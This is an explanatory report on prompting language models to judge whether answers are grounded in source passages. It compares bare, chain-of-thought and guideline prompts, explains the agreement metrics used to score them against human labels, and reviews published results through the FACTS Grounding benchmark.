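# Language-model judges of faithfulness to source passages: zero-shot, chain-of-thought and guideline prompts compared

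## What the judge is asked to do, and how its agreement with people is measured

Large language models often work from a supplied text (the source passage), such as a news article to summarise, a contract to answer questions about, or a few pages found by a search system. Readers usually want to know whether the source passage supports the model's answer. A language-model judge is a model that receives the passage, the answer and a written instruction (the prompt), and returns a label. The simplest setup has two labels. An answer is *grounded*, or faithful, if the source passage supports every factual claim in it, and *ungrounded* otherwise.

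People judged faithfulness before models did, and researchers still test model judges against human labels. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, call human evaluation the gold standard, but also slow, expensive and prone to subjective variation. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, for example, used nine paid full-time annotators, trained them in stages, and had five people judge each example. Long answers take even more work because someone has to check them claim by claim, which is why *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about audio recordings, uses a model judge.

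The older automatic measures are cheap to run but crude. Some count the word sequences that two texts share, and these correlate poorly with human judgements of factual correctness. Others compare numerical representations of meaning, and can give a high score to two sentences on the same subject that state different facts. Small classifiers trained to spot factual errors are better suited to the task. But Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that such classifiers either accept only short inputs or cannot do the reasoning the check requires, and the documents in their Google benchmark run to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Malin and colleagues found that, among evaluators, large language models commonly have the scores that correlate best with human judgement. Anyone can also rewrite a model's prompt in a minute, without training anything,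 so it matters how rewriting affects the model's judgements.

### Grounded, true and helpful

Take this short passage:

> The Forth Bridge carries trains across the Firth of Forth in Scotland. It opened in March 1890. Painters completed a full repaint in 2011.

Suppose a user asks a model to describe the bridge from this passage alone. Here are four possible answers.

| Answer | Relation to the passage | True in the world? | Label |
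|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in the nineteenth century." | supported | yes | grounded |
| "The bridge opened in 1964." | contradicted | no | ungrounded |
| "The bridge is a UNESCO World Heritage Site." | unsupported but true | yes | ungrounded |
| "Happy to help with anything else!" | no factual claim | does not apply | grounded |

The words "nineteenth century" don't appear in the passage, but they follow from the date, so support includes inference. Under Rashkin and colleagues' test, a statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". In their example, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968). The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes the test, although the reader has to subtract one date from the other.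 If a chatbot's reply is just "he was 25 years old", the annotator first uses the conversation so far to expand it into a sentence that can stand alone.

Some inferences are harder to classify. In another of their examples, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the theatrical editions. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether the source supports the claim.

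Groundedness and truth differ in the UNESCO answer. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material that the source does not contain. Added material can be correct. One summary in their study correctly gave the year of a London mayoral election as 2016, though the article never mentioned the year. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they examined were wrong.

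Conventions differ on whether a true addition should count against an answer. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true background knowledge in a summary if it improved the summary, and noted that researchers had no consensus on this. Jacovi and colleagues require the model to answer from the document alone. This report uses the strict convention from here on, so the UNESCO answer is ungrounded. Under this convention, an answer can also be grounded but false. If the passage had a misprint that gave 1980 as the opening year, "The bridge opened in 1980" would be such an answer. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate check.

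The fourth answer is grounded only because it makes no claims that need support. Jacovi and colleagues explicitly pass sentences that need no grounding, whereas the formal definition by Rashkin and colleagues covers only declarative statements and leaves questions and the like for future work. Either way, the answer is unhelpful, and helpfulness needs a separate check. In a less obvious example from the FACTS benchmark, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the reply is that the company "faced challenges". The financial report supports this reply, but the reply doesn't give the reasons, so the benchmark uses a second prompt to disqualify such replies.

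Most real answers contain several claims, and both Rashkin and colleagues and Jacovi and colleagues count the whole answer as ungrounded if any claim is unsupported. For example, "The bridge opened in March 1890 and is a UNESCO World Heritage Site" is ungrounded if the source passage supports only the opening date. This rule penalizes long answers because each additional sentence is another chance to fail. It also gives an answer with one unsupported claim in twenty sentences the same label as an answer that is entirely made up.

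### Three styles of prompt

A *bare prompt* asks for the verdict and little else. For the bridge passage it might read:

> Is the answer below grounded in the passage? Reply "grounded" or "ungrounded" only.

A *chain-of-thought prompt* makes the model write out its reasoning before the verdict:

> Is the answer below grounded in the passage? Explain your reasoning step by step, then reply "grounded" or "ungrounded".

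A *guideline prompt* resembles the instructions that human annotators receive:

> Label the answer "grounded" if the passage supports every factual claim in it. Label it "ungrounded" if the passage contradicts even one claim, or does not contain enough to infer it. Use only the passage. A claim you know to be true from elsewhere still counts as unsupported. Accept paraphrase and simple inference, such as working out a century from a year. Ignore greetings and offers of help. Reply only "grounded" or "ungrounded".

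The UNESCO answer shows how the three prompts differ. The bare prompt does not specify whether outside knowledge counts. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the judge will probably write that the passage does not mention UNESCO, but it could still accept the claim because it is well known, since the instruction does not rule that out. The guideline prompt does specify whether outside knowledge counts, but it leaves the judge no room to work through a long answer before giving a verdict. Asking for reasoning should therefore help most when the judge fails to compare the texts carefully, and guidelines should help most when it compares them well but applies the wrong standard. The experiments test this prediction only in part.

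Human annotators usually get both. Rashkin and colleagues gave theirs written instructions, under which misleading wording, missing important context or a slightly altered detail all count as failures. In a pilot round of 50 to 100 items, the annotators also had to justify every rating in writing. The researchers used those justifications to find common mistakes, and later added difficult cases that the annotators had collected to the guidelines.

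### What "zero-shot" means

Papers often call the bare prompt "zero-shot" and contrast it with chain of thought. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, used the term more narrowly, for a prompt with an instruction and no demonstrations. It used "one-shot" for one demonstration and "few-shot" for as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. All three prompts above are zero-shot in this sense, including the long one. A guideline prompt stops being zero-shot only when it includes a labelled example.

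Chain-of-thought prompting began as a few-shot method, in which the prompt contained solved problems with their reasoning written out. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) then showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could replace the solved problems. They tested examples and reasoning separately and together on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. An OpenAI model of the time solved 17.7% of the problems with neither. Eight examples without reasoning raised this to 33.8%, the single sentence without examples to 78.7%, and eight examples with reasoning to 93.0%.

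On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the same sentence lowered the model's accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. Checking an answer against a passage sometimes takes arithmetic and sometimes only careful reading, so we can't assume that a judge would show gains as large as the earlier ones or a similar drop.

### Four features of a prompt

The style names overlap, so describing a prompt by its features is safer. Four features account for most of the differences between the prompts that researchers have compared.

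One difference between the prompts is whether they ask for reasoning before the verdict. A language model writes text in order, so an explanation that comes after the verdict cannot change it.

Prompts also differ in how much they define. Some define nothing, some give a one-sentence definition, and others give pages of rules. In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) put the same one-sentence definition of consistency in their direct and chain-of-thought prompts, and called both zero-shot. Definitions can also be specific to one item. In *MISHAP-Bench*, the judge receives general instructions and a rubric for each question that sets out what counts as grounded.

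A prompt can have the judge label the whole answer or each sentence separately. In the second case, a program or the model itself then combines the labels under the one-bad-claim rule. Judging each sentence makes it harder to skip a claim, but it also creates more chances to fail a good answer by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of good sentences, independently of one another, a perfectly grounded answer of ten sentences has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of failing. The unit can also be larger than one answer. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of geographic reasoning, the judge labelled the outputs of sixteen anonymised configurations for a city in a single pass.

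The last feature is whether the prompt shows labelled examples. Brown and colleagues note that people who hire online workers commonly include one demonstration, because an instruction alone can leave the content or format of the task unclear. Examples can also convey a definition without stating it. For instance, a labelled UNESCO case would teach the judge the rule about outside knowledge.

The three bridge prompts differ only in the reasoning they ask for and the definition they give. All of them ask the judge to assess the whole answer, and none includes an example. Prompts in published comparisons are seldom so closely matched, and when two prompts differ in three features at once, we can't tell from their scores which feature caused a difference.

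### Counting the errors

To score a judge, researchers compare its labels with people's labels for the same answers. Each answer falls into one of four groups according to its two labels, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the numbers of answers in those groups.

| | Judge: grounded | Judge: ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| **People: grounded** | *a* | *b* (false alarms) |
| **People: ungrounded** | *c* (missed errors) | *d* |

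A *missed error* is an ungrounded answer that the judge passes as grounded, and a *false alarm* is a grounded answer that the judge marks as ungrounded. The missed-error rate is *c* / (*c* + *d*), and the false-alarm rate is *b* / (*a* + *b*). With *N* for the total, the summary measures are:

- Accuracy = (*a* + *d*) / *N*
- Balanced accuracy = ½ × [*a* / (*a* + *b*) + *d* / (*c* + *d*)]
- Macro-F1 = ½ × [2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) + 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*)]
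- Cohen's kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on grounded answers and its accuracy on ungrounded answers. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is how often a label is correct when the judge gives it, and recall is how often the judge gives the label when it is correct. In the formula for kappa, Po is the observed agreement, which here equals accuracy. Pe is the agreement expected by chance between two raters who use each label as often as the judge and the human raters do: [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*) + (*c* + *d*)(*b* + *d*)] / *N*².

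Suppose that people find 85 of 100 answers grounded. Judge A passes all 100. Judge B flags 10 of the 15 ungrounded answers, but also flags 12 grounded ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | 85, 0, 15, 0 | 73, 12, 5, 10 |
| Missed-error rate | 100% | 33% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 14% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 83% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 76% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
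| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 |

Judge A, which labels every answer grounded, has slightly higher accuracy than Judge B (85% against 83%), but Judge B scores much higher on the other three measures. Judge A's F1 score for the ungrounded label is zero, which halves its macro-F1. Its 85% agreement is exactly what chance predicts for a rater that always gives the same label, so its kappa is zero. For Judge B, which passes 78 answers and flags 22, chance agreement is 0.85 × 0.78 + 0.15 × 0.22 = 0.696, and kappa is (0.83 − 0.696) / (1 − 0.696) = 0.44. The example's 85:15 split of grounded to ungrounded answers is close to the 87:13 split in the set on which Jacovi and colleagues tested their judge prompts.

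Papers differ in which class they call positive, so a reader has to check this before comparing their error rates. Jacovi and colleagues treat "accurate" as positive, so their false positive rate is the rate of missed errors. Luo and colleagues treat inconsistent summaries as positive when they discuss their results, so a false positive would be a false alarm. Their table of datasets seems to do the opposite. It lists 10.2% positives for a dataset from Maynez and colleagues, who found hallucinations in more than 70% of summaries, so "positive" there must mean consistent. The choice of positive class affects precision, recall and the F1 score of a single class, but not accuracy, balanced accuracy, macro-F1 or kappa.

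### Which measure to trust

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that balanced accuracy is the best single number for choosing a judge, partly because it does not depend on the mix of good and bad answers in the test set. If Judge B graded 50 good and 50 bad answers with the same two error rates, its balanced accuracy would stay at 76%, but its accuracy would drop from 83% to 76%, its macro-F1 would rise from 0.72 to 0.76 and its kappa from 0.44 to 0.53. Scores on those three measures are therefore hard to compare between datasets.

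Their other reason is that developers often use a judge to estimate how frequently a system produces ungrounded answers. If the true share is *x*, the judge will report (1 − missed-error rate) × *x* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *x*). Judge B reports that 22% of answers are ungrounded where people find 15%. More importantly, a judge shrinks differences between systems to (1 − missed-error rate − false-alarm rate) times their true size, and this factor equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. For Judge B the factor is 0.53, so two systems that truly differ by 10 percentage points appear to differ by about 5. Judge A reports no ungrounded answers for any system.

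Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy can rank judges differently. Collot and colleagues describe two judges on a set of 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which broke a rule. One caught 76% of the violations with a false-alarm rate of 15%; the other caught 57% with a rate of 8%. The first judge has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), but the second has the higher macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68). In 100,000 simulated contests, choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that best ranked the systems 75.2% of the time, against 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for accuracy. The simulated judges had error rates between 0 and 100%, however, so the advantage may be different when all the candidates are reasonably accurate. Balanced accuracy also gives the two error rates equal weight. A hospital that uses a judge to hold back unsupported medical answers may care far more about missed errors than false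 alarms, and should look at the two rates separately.

When nearly all items belong to one class, chance agreement is so high that kappa can be very low even if the raters rarely disagree. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three people classify 57 clinical trials. On one question, where almost every trial fell into the same category, observed agreement was 0.842 and kappa was 0.042. They warn of this effect when a single class exceeds about 60% of the items, and many test sets for judges are well above that level. The judge in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* followed the same annotation guide as the human annotator and agreed with that person on 85.0% of labels, the same raw agreement as Judge A's. Yet its kappa was 0.685, because the labels were spread more evenly and chance agreement was only about 0.52. Kappa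 also does not show the direction of the errors. In 65% of the disagreements, that judge had given the more severe label.

Collot and colleagues object to kappa because it measures consistency between two raters, and they argue that correcting for chance is beside the point when the truth is known. The statistics paper *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* makes a similar distinction, reserving "validity" for agreement with a gold standard and "reliability" for agreement between raters. The objection depends on an accurate gold standard, however, and human labels contain errors. Where people disagree among themselves, kappa is useful because the same measure applies to two people and to a person and a model. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.801 between two people, across 1,994 items with three human annotations each, and used this as the benchmark for 54 model judges.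 Scores from 36 of the judges correlated with human scores at 0.80 or more, but only 27 of those judges also reached the top tier on kappa. The two measures can differ because a judge that always scores one point too high correlates perfectly with human scores without ever matching them.

Averages can similarly hide disagreement on individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored the answers from 0 to 2, using a prompt with a rubric and three examples. For groundedness, the judge's average was 1.667 and the human average was 1.632, but weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more, was 0.400. For correctness, which the judge scored separately, weighted kappa was 0.144.

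## ChatGPT in 2023: a yes-or-no question against step-by-step reasoning

In 2023, Luo and colleagues made the first close comparison of a bare prompt with a chain-of-thought prompt for this task. Their judge was gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early version of the model behind ChatGPT. Newer models have replaced it and its scores are outdated, but the comparison is still useful because the two prompts differ so little. Both ask whether a summary is consistent with an article, and both define consistency as meaning that "all information in the summary is supported by the article". The bare prompt ends with "Answer (yes or no)", while the chain-of-thought prompt ends with "Explain your reasoning step by step then answer (yes or no) the question". Both ask for one label for the whole summary, and neither includes a labelled example.

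The researchers sent each request separately so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. They counted hedged verdicts such as "mostly consistent" as inconsistent, which may have affected the two prompts differently, since a written explanation leaves more room for hedging than a one-word answer. They also tried few-shot prompts, but the results shifted with the labels, order and number of the examples, and they left them for later work.

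### The SummaC datasets

The summaries and human labels came from *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of machine-written news summaries that combines six existing datasets and converts their labels to "consistent" or "inconsistent". The articles come from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. Summarizers trained on CNN/Daily Mail tend to copy sentences almost whole, while those trained on XSum rephrase much more.

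In these datasets "consistent" mostly means "grounded". In XSumFaith, for instance, added information makes a summary inconsistent even if it is true. SummEval's annotators rated consistency from 1 to 5, and a summary counts as consistent only if every annotator gave it a 5. In Polytope, however, a summary that merely left something out could also count as inconsistent. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, later changed those labels to consistent, on the grounds that omissions don't affect factual consistency. The definition in the two prompts doesn't mention omissions, so a judge that followed it correctly would be marked wrong on such summaries in Polytope.

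The human labels also vary in reliability. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranges from 0.53 for FRANK to 0.80 for XSumFaith. Polytope and FactCC had only one annotator per summary, so they have no kappa value.

The last two columns of this table give the judge's balanced accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score 50.

| Dataset | Articles | Test summaries | Share consistent | Bare | Chain-of-thought |
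|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | CNN/Daily Mail | 400 | 49.8% | 63.3 | 74.3 |
| XSumFaith | XSum | 1,250 | 10.2% | 64.7 | 63.1 |
| Polytope | CNN/Daily Mail | 634 | 6.6% | 56.9 | 61.4 |
| FactCC | CNN/Daily Mail | 503 | 85.0% | 74.7 | 79.5 |
| SummEval | CNN/Daily Mail | 850 | 90.6% | 76.5 | 83.3 |
| FRANK | both | 1,575 | 33.2% | 80.9 | 82.6 |

Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step raised its score on five of the six datasets and its average from 69.5 to 74.0. With this prompt, it also beat the best specialised program on CoGenSumm, SummEval and FRANK. It had no training for the task, whereas the specialised programs that output scores had cut-offs tuned for each dataset. On FactCC, it scored ten points below the best program.

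### Missed errors and word overlap

The chain-of-thought judge was far too lenient. On every dataset except XSumFaith, it recognised more than 95% of the consistent summaries but missed many of the inconsistent ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recognition rates, so a score of 74.3% on CoGenSumm means that the judge caught at most 2 × 74.3 − 95 = 53.6% of the inconsistent summaries and missed at least 46%. Even on SummEval, its best dataset, it missed at least 28%. Luo and colleagues gave this breakdown only for the chain-of-thought prompt, so we don't know which kind of error the reasoning reduced.

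The researchers suspected that the judge relied on word overlap. Most summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles share long stretches of text with the article, and a small change can make a summary false while almost every word still matches. One article reported that people on Centrelink payments (Australian welfare benefits) provided half of the income of the company Radio Rentals. The summary dropped "half of", which implied that these customers provided all of the company's income. The judge labeled this summary consistent.

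The researchers then showed the judge the same faulty sentence next to a correct one and asked which was more consistent with the article. This time it chose the correct sentence and identified the missing proportion in the other. Over 373 such pairs, it was right 85.2% of the time, slightly more often than people (83.9%). So the judge could detect small differences in meaning, at least when it had a second sentence for comparison. This is of limited use in practice, because someone checking a generated answer doesn't usually have a correct version to compare it with.

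XSumFaith fits the overlap explanation too. Its summaries share fewer words with their articles, and the judge leaned towards "inconsistent" on them. But XSumFaith also differs from the other datasets in its kinds of error, so this is weak evidence on its own. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and Zhang, 2022) offers better evidence, from before ChatGPT. It compared the scores that 23 language models gave to a consistent and an inconsistent summary of the same article. The consistent summary generally scored higher, but the inconsistent one scored higher if it appeared word for word in the article, where a sentence can be accurate in context but misleading alone. However, these scores measured which text the model favoured as a continuation, and the study did not ask the models for a verdict.

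GPT-4 was lenient as well. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) tested it on summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings, using a bare prompt with a one-sentence definition. GPT-4 judged each sentence separately, and a summary failed if any sentence failed. For summaries of an interview's main topics, GPT-4 missed 69.0% of the inconsistent summaries and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the consistent ones. For the meetings, the rates were 46.1% and 4.5%. The judges in this study were best at spotting information from outside the source, perhaps because unfamiliar names and events stand out. They were worse at spotting errors that rearrange the source's own material, as the overlap explanation would predict.

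ChatGPT also wrongly marked down some consistent summaries. In another test, Luo and colleagues asked it to rate consistency from 1 to 10. One summary said only that the football pundit Paul Merson was unhappy about a player's call-up to the England squad. Three experts gave it full marks for consistency, but ChatGPT gave it a 1 because the summary left out the context of the dispute. The prompt had defined a 10 as a summary with only supported statements, but ChatGPT applied a different standard.

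### Verdicts that came before the reasoning

The chain-of-thought prompt asked for reasoning first and the answer second, but the judge often gave its verdict first, so the explanation came too late to influence it. One summary said that Italy's prime minister, Matteo Renzi, had won the latest stage of a vote in parliament. According to the article, the lower house had given final approval to a bill by 334 votes to 61. The judge's output began with the verdict that the summary was consistent with the article, then cited the lower house's vote as the reason and ended with "yes".

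Luo and colleagues call this case false reasoning because the article also mentions that bills often need the approval of both houses. But that remark is about the Italian system in general, and the quoted part of the article arguably supports the summary. The example is therefore better evidence about the order of the judge's answers than about its mistakes.

The researchers write that such answers were "not rare" but give no count. If the verdict often came first, it is odd that the prompt raised the scores at all. Perhaps enough answers did begin with reasoning. The different final line may also have changed the judge's first words, or longer answers may have contained more hedges, which counted as "inconsistent". The published scores aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is correct.

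Tang and colleagues saw the same pattern with their interviews and meetings. When they asked models in a small trial to explain before answering, the explanations tended to open with a sentence that gave the verdict. So for the main experiment they told the models to start with "Yes" or "No" and then explain briefly. Compared with the bare prompt, this changed GPT-4's balanced accuracy by no more than 1.2 points on any of four groups of summaries. GPT-3.5's fell on three of the four, by up to 4.2 points. GPT-3.5's answers were also less consistent across repeated runs of the same request, with kappa falling from 0.57 to 0.44 on the interviews.

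Later prompts use the response format to put the reasoning before the answer. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), the prompt tells the model to think step by step and then list the errors under a "Final Output" heading at the end. A program can then read only that list and ignore any earlier answer, but the model can still commit to an answer in its first sentence.

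### Attempts to repeat the gain

Tang, Goyal and colleagues soon ran the same two prompts and got the opposite result. In 2023 they tested ChatGPT on AggreFact, a benchmark they had made by merging nine datasets. They divided the summaries into six groups, by article collection and by how modern the summarizer was. The prompt without step-by-step reasoning scored higher in all six, by 4.1 to 16.5 points.

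The two studies can be compared directly on one part of AggreFact, which contains the same 503 FactCC summaries that the first study used. On these summaries, the bare prompt scored 79.3 and the chain-of-thought prompt 69.7, whereas Luo and colleagues had reported 74.7 and 79.5. The cause of this reversal is unclear. The two teams may have used different versions of ChatGPT or treated hedged answers differently, and a model's answers also vary from run to run. Because chain-of-thought prompting gained about five points in one study and lost almost ten in the other on the same summaries, its effect is not dependable.

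A year later, Chandler, Surve and Su (2024), in *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)*, tested both prompts again with GPT-3.5. The bare prompt scored higher on all four datasets: 62.1 against 55.4, 64.3 against 62.5, 63.6 against 63.1 and 69.0 against 66.8. The 95% confidence intervals overlap on every dataset, so the individual differences could be due to chance, but the results show no sign of the original gain from step-by-step reasoning.

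Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, compared more kinds of prompt and more models, but on a small and artificial test. They took 150 items from FactCC, of which 25 were correct and 125 contained a planted error, such as a changed date or a "he" in place of "she". Of the twelve models that could handle the longer prompts, eight scored higher with chain-of-thought prompts than with short zero-shot ones. GPT-4, the strongest model, fell from 91.3 to 85.7, and ChatGPT stayed about level (84.3 and 84.0). With only 25 correct items, changing the verdict on one of them moves a prompt's balanced accuracy by two points. Some of the chain-of-thought prompts also contained labelled examples, which may account for part of the difference in scores.

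The same study tested prompts that ask for the answer first and the evidence afterwards. According to the scores in its table, reasoning first did better for ten of the twelve models. ChatGPT was one of the two exceptions, scoring 86.3 when answering first and 84.0 when reasoning first. According to the paper's text, however, answering first did better for eight of the twelve. Going by the table, the order matters when a model follows it. Other wording mattered even more. Giving GPT-4 the role of a journalist checking a text before publication lowered its score to 66.3.

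Laban and colleagues also had annotators check more than 3,600 of the explanations that sixteen models gave for their verdicts. Only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Bard (a Google chatbot) correctly explained the error more than half the time. ChatGPT was more accurate than Claude on the yes-or-no question but gave only about half as many correct explanations, so a model could reach the correct verdict without identifying the actual error.

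However, GPT-4's explanations helped expose mistakes in the human labels. An annotator read its explanations for the 101 AggreFact summaries that people had labelled consistent but GPT-4 had flagged, and found that 80 of them identified a real inconsistency. The researchers estimated that at least 6% of the benchmark labels they examined were wrong. A judge that catches such an error is marked down for a false alarm, so differences of a few points between prompts are hard to interpret.

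### Combining several prompts

Chandler and colleagues also tried combining prompts. They used GPT-4 to write a varied set, most of which mix chain-of-thought and guideline features by giving the judge numbered steps to work through and explicit criteria to apply. One lists sixteen types of error to look for. Another was among the five best prompts even though it includes an instruction to compare the results of several automatic metrics, which the judge had no means of running.

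In their system, DEEP, each prompt produces a verdict of "supported" or "not supported". A small statistical model, trained on other datasets, weights the verdicts and combines them into a probability that the summary is consistent. The best combination beat the best single prompt by 2.8, 2.2 and 6.5 points on three datasets and was 0.3 points behind on the fourth. The researchers call these gains optimistic because they picked the best combination for each dataset after seeing the results. The improvement over the best earlier methods was statistically significant on only one dataset, HaluEval, which pairs each article with one sound summary and one containing invented material.

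Even very strict wording did not remove the leniency. One DEEP prompt tells the judge to answer "supported" only if it is 100 percent confident, and "not supported" whenever it is unsure. With this prompt, GPT-4 Turbo recognised 96.5% of the sound summaries in HaluEval and had a balanced accuracy of 71.5%, which means it passed 53.5% of the summaries with invented material.

### What has replaced these judges

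GPT-3.5 and the first versions of GPT-4 are no longer serious choices for a judge, and researchers have since given Luo and colleagues' prompt to newer models. Many current judges are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. For these models, a request to think step by step no longer separates the two prompt styles as it did in 2023.

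Judges now often also check an answer claim by claim. In *HalluScan* (2026), the judge splits the answer into claims, decides whether each has support, and reports the fraction that do. Unlike the one-bad-claim rule, the fraction shows how much of an answer is unsupported. But the prompt includes an instruction to use general knowledge as well as the supplied text, so the judge could accept the true but unsupported claim that the Forth Bridge is a UNESCO site.

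Missed errors are still a concern in recent work. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, reports that judges can reward fluent writing despite factual mistakes and are unreliable at detecting invented facts in summaries of clinical documents.

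## FACTS Grounding: seven prompts tested on three judge models

The 2023 experiments mostly used short news summaries, but assistants now write longer answers from longer documents. Jacovi and colleagues tested judge prompts on such material while building FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard that ranks models by how often their answers use only information from a supplied document. The documents average 2,500 tokens and come from fields such as medicine, law and finance. Most requests are to find facts, or to find and summarise them.

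FACTS Grounding tested seven prompt templates on each of three judge models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on a private set of model responses and kept the template with the highest macro-F1 for each judge.

The paper reports that this set has 402 responses, 87% of them grounded, but the error rates in its results table don't fit those figures. All 21 rows fit a set of 406 responses, with 344 grounded and 62 ungrounded (85% and 15%). For example, a missed-error rate of 20.97% is 13 out of 62. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to affect the conclusions. Using the totals of 62 and 344, every percentage can be converted back into a number of responses.

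### The seven templates

The *response-level* template is a chain-of-thought prompt. It defines a response as accurate if the evidence supports it, and inaccurate if it contradicts the evidence or the judge can't verify it. The template then gives the user's question, the document and the response, and ends with "Let's think step-by-step."

The *implicit span-level* template repeats that definition word for word but ends with different instructions. The judge must break the response into sentences, label each one, and then give a final answer under the one-bad-claim rule. It fills in a form and doesn't have to explain its labels.

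In the *span-level* template, the judge receives a separate request for each span (a piece of the response), along with the question, the document and the full response. It has to label the span and point to the evidence for the label. A span passes if it contains nothing to verify. Every request repeats the document, so for a response with twelve spans and a document of average length, the judge would read about 30,000 tokens of document text.

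The two *JSON* templates, named for the structured format of the judge's reply, are guideline prompts. They define four sentence labels: supported, unsupported, contradictory, and one for sentences that need no support, such as greetings and opinions. The judge labels the response sentence by sentence, giving a short rationale for each label and, for most labels, quoting an excerpt from the document. Both templates include a worked example about apples and bananas. The judge writes each label before its rationale, so the rationale can influence only the labels of later sentences. The "JSON" template is a stricter version of "JSON (alt)".

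*JSON with double-check* starts with the JSON template. The judge then gets a second prompt and must answer only "yes" or "no" for each sentence, depending on whether the context supports it. The context in this prompt is the excerpt the judge quoted the first time, not the whole document.

The last template is named after SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. Jacovi and colleagues print the other six templates in their appendix but not this one, and it is also missing from MoritzLaurer's collection of the prompts, *facts-grounding-prompts*. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which reuses SimpleQA's grading scheme for another test, describes a grader that compares a response with a known correct answer and has examples in its instructions. It is unclear how Jacovi and colleagues adapted such a prompt to a long document.

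| Template | Reasoning before the verdict | Definitions | Unit | Labelled example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level | yes, step by step | one sentence | whole response | no |
| Implicit span-level | sentence labels only | one sentence, plus the one-bad-claim rule | each sentence, in one request | no |
| Span-level | not required | one sentence, plus a rule for spans with nothing to verify | each span, in its own request | no |
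| JSON (alt) | rationale after each label | four labels | each sentence, in one request | yes |
| JSON | rationale after each label | four labels, plus strictness rules | each sentence, in one request | yes |
| JSON with double-check | as JSON, then none | as JSON, then none | each sentence, twice | as JSON, then none |
| SimpleQA | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

None of the six printed templates is a bare prompt for the whole response, so the experiment can't show whether "Let's think step-by-step" helped or hurt. There is also no template that combines detailed rules with a single verdict on the whole response, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of splitting the response up. Only a few pairs of templates are similar enough to compare directly.

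### Missed errors and false alarms

Each cell below gives the missed-error rate and then the false-alarm rate, in per cent.

| Template | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level | 72.6 / 6.7 | 95.2 / 4.1 | 93.5 / 1.2 |
| Implicit span-level | 45.2 / 11.3 | 87.1 / 1.5 | 87.1 / 3.2 |
| Span-level | 21.0 / 22.4 | 79.0 / 10.2 | 64.5 / 10.2 |
| JSON (alt) | 46.8 / 30.8 | 69.4 / 4.1 | 53.2 / 11.6 |
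| JSON | 33.9 / 35.5 | 56.5 / 5.2 | 32.3 / 17.2 |
| JSON with double-check | 25.8 / 48.8 | 37.1 / 21.2 | 17.7 / 39.2 |
| SimpleQA | 88.7 / 1.5 | 93.5 / 1.2 | 98.4 / 1.5 |

With the step-by-step prompt for the whole response, Gemini caught 3 of the 62 ungrounded responses, GPT-4o caught 4 and Claude caught 17. These judges were much stronger than the ChatGPT of 2023 but at least as lenient. Asking for reasoning was not enough on long responses, possibly because the prompt doesn't list the steps. A judge can follow it by describing how the response generally matches the document, without checking the one sentence that doesn't match.

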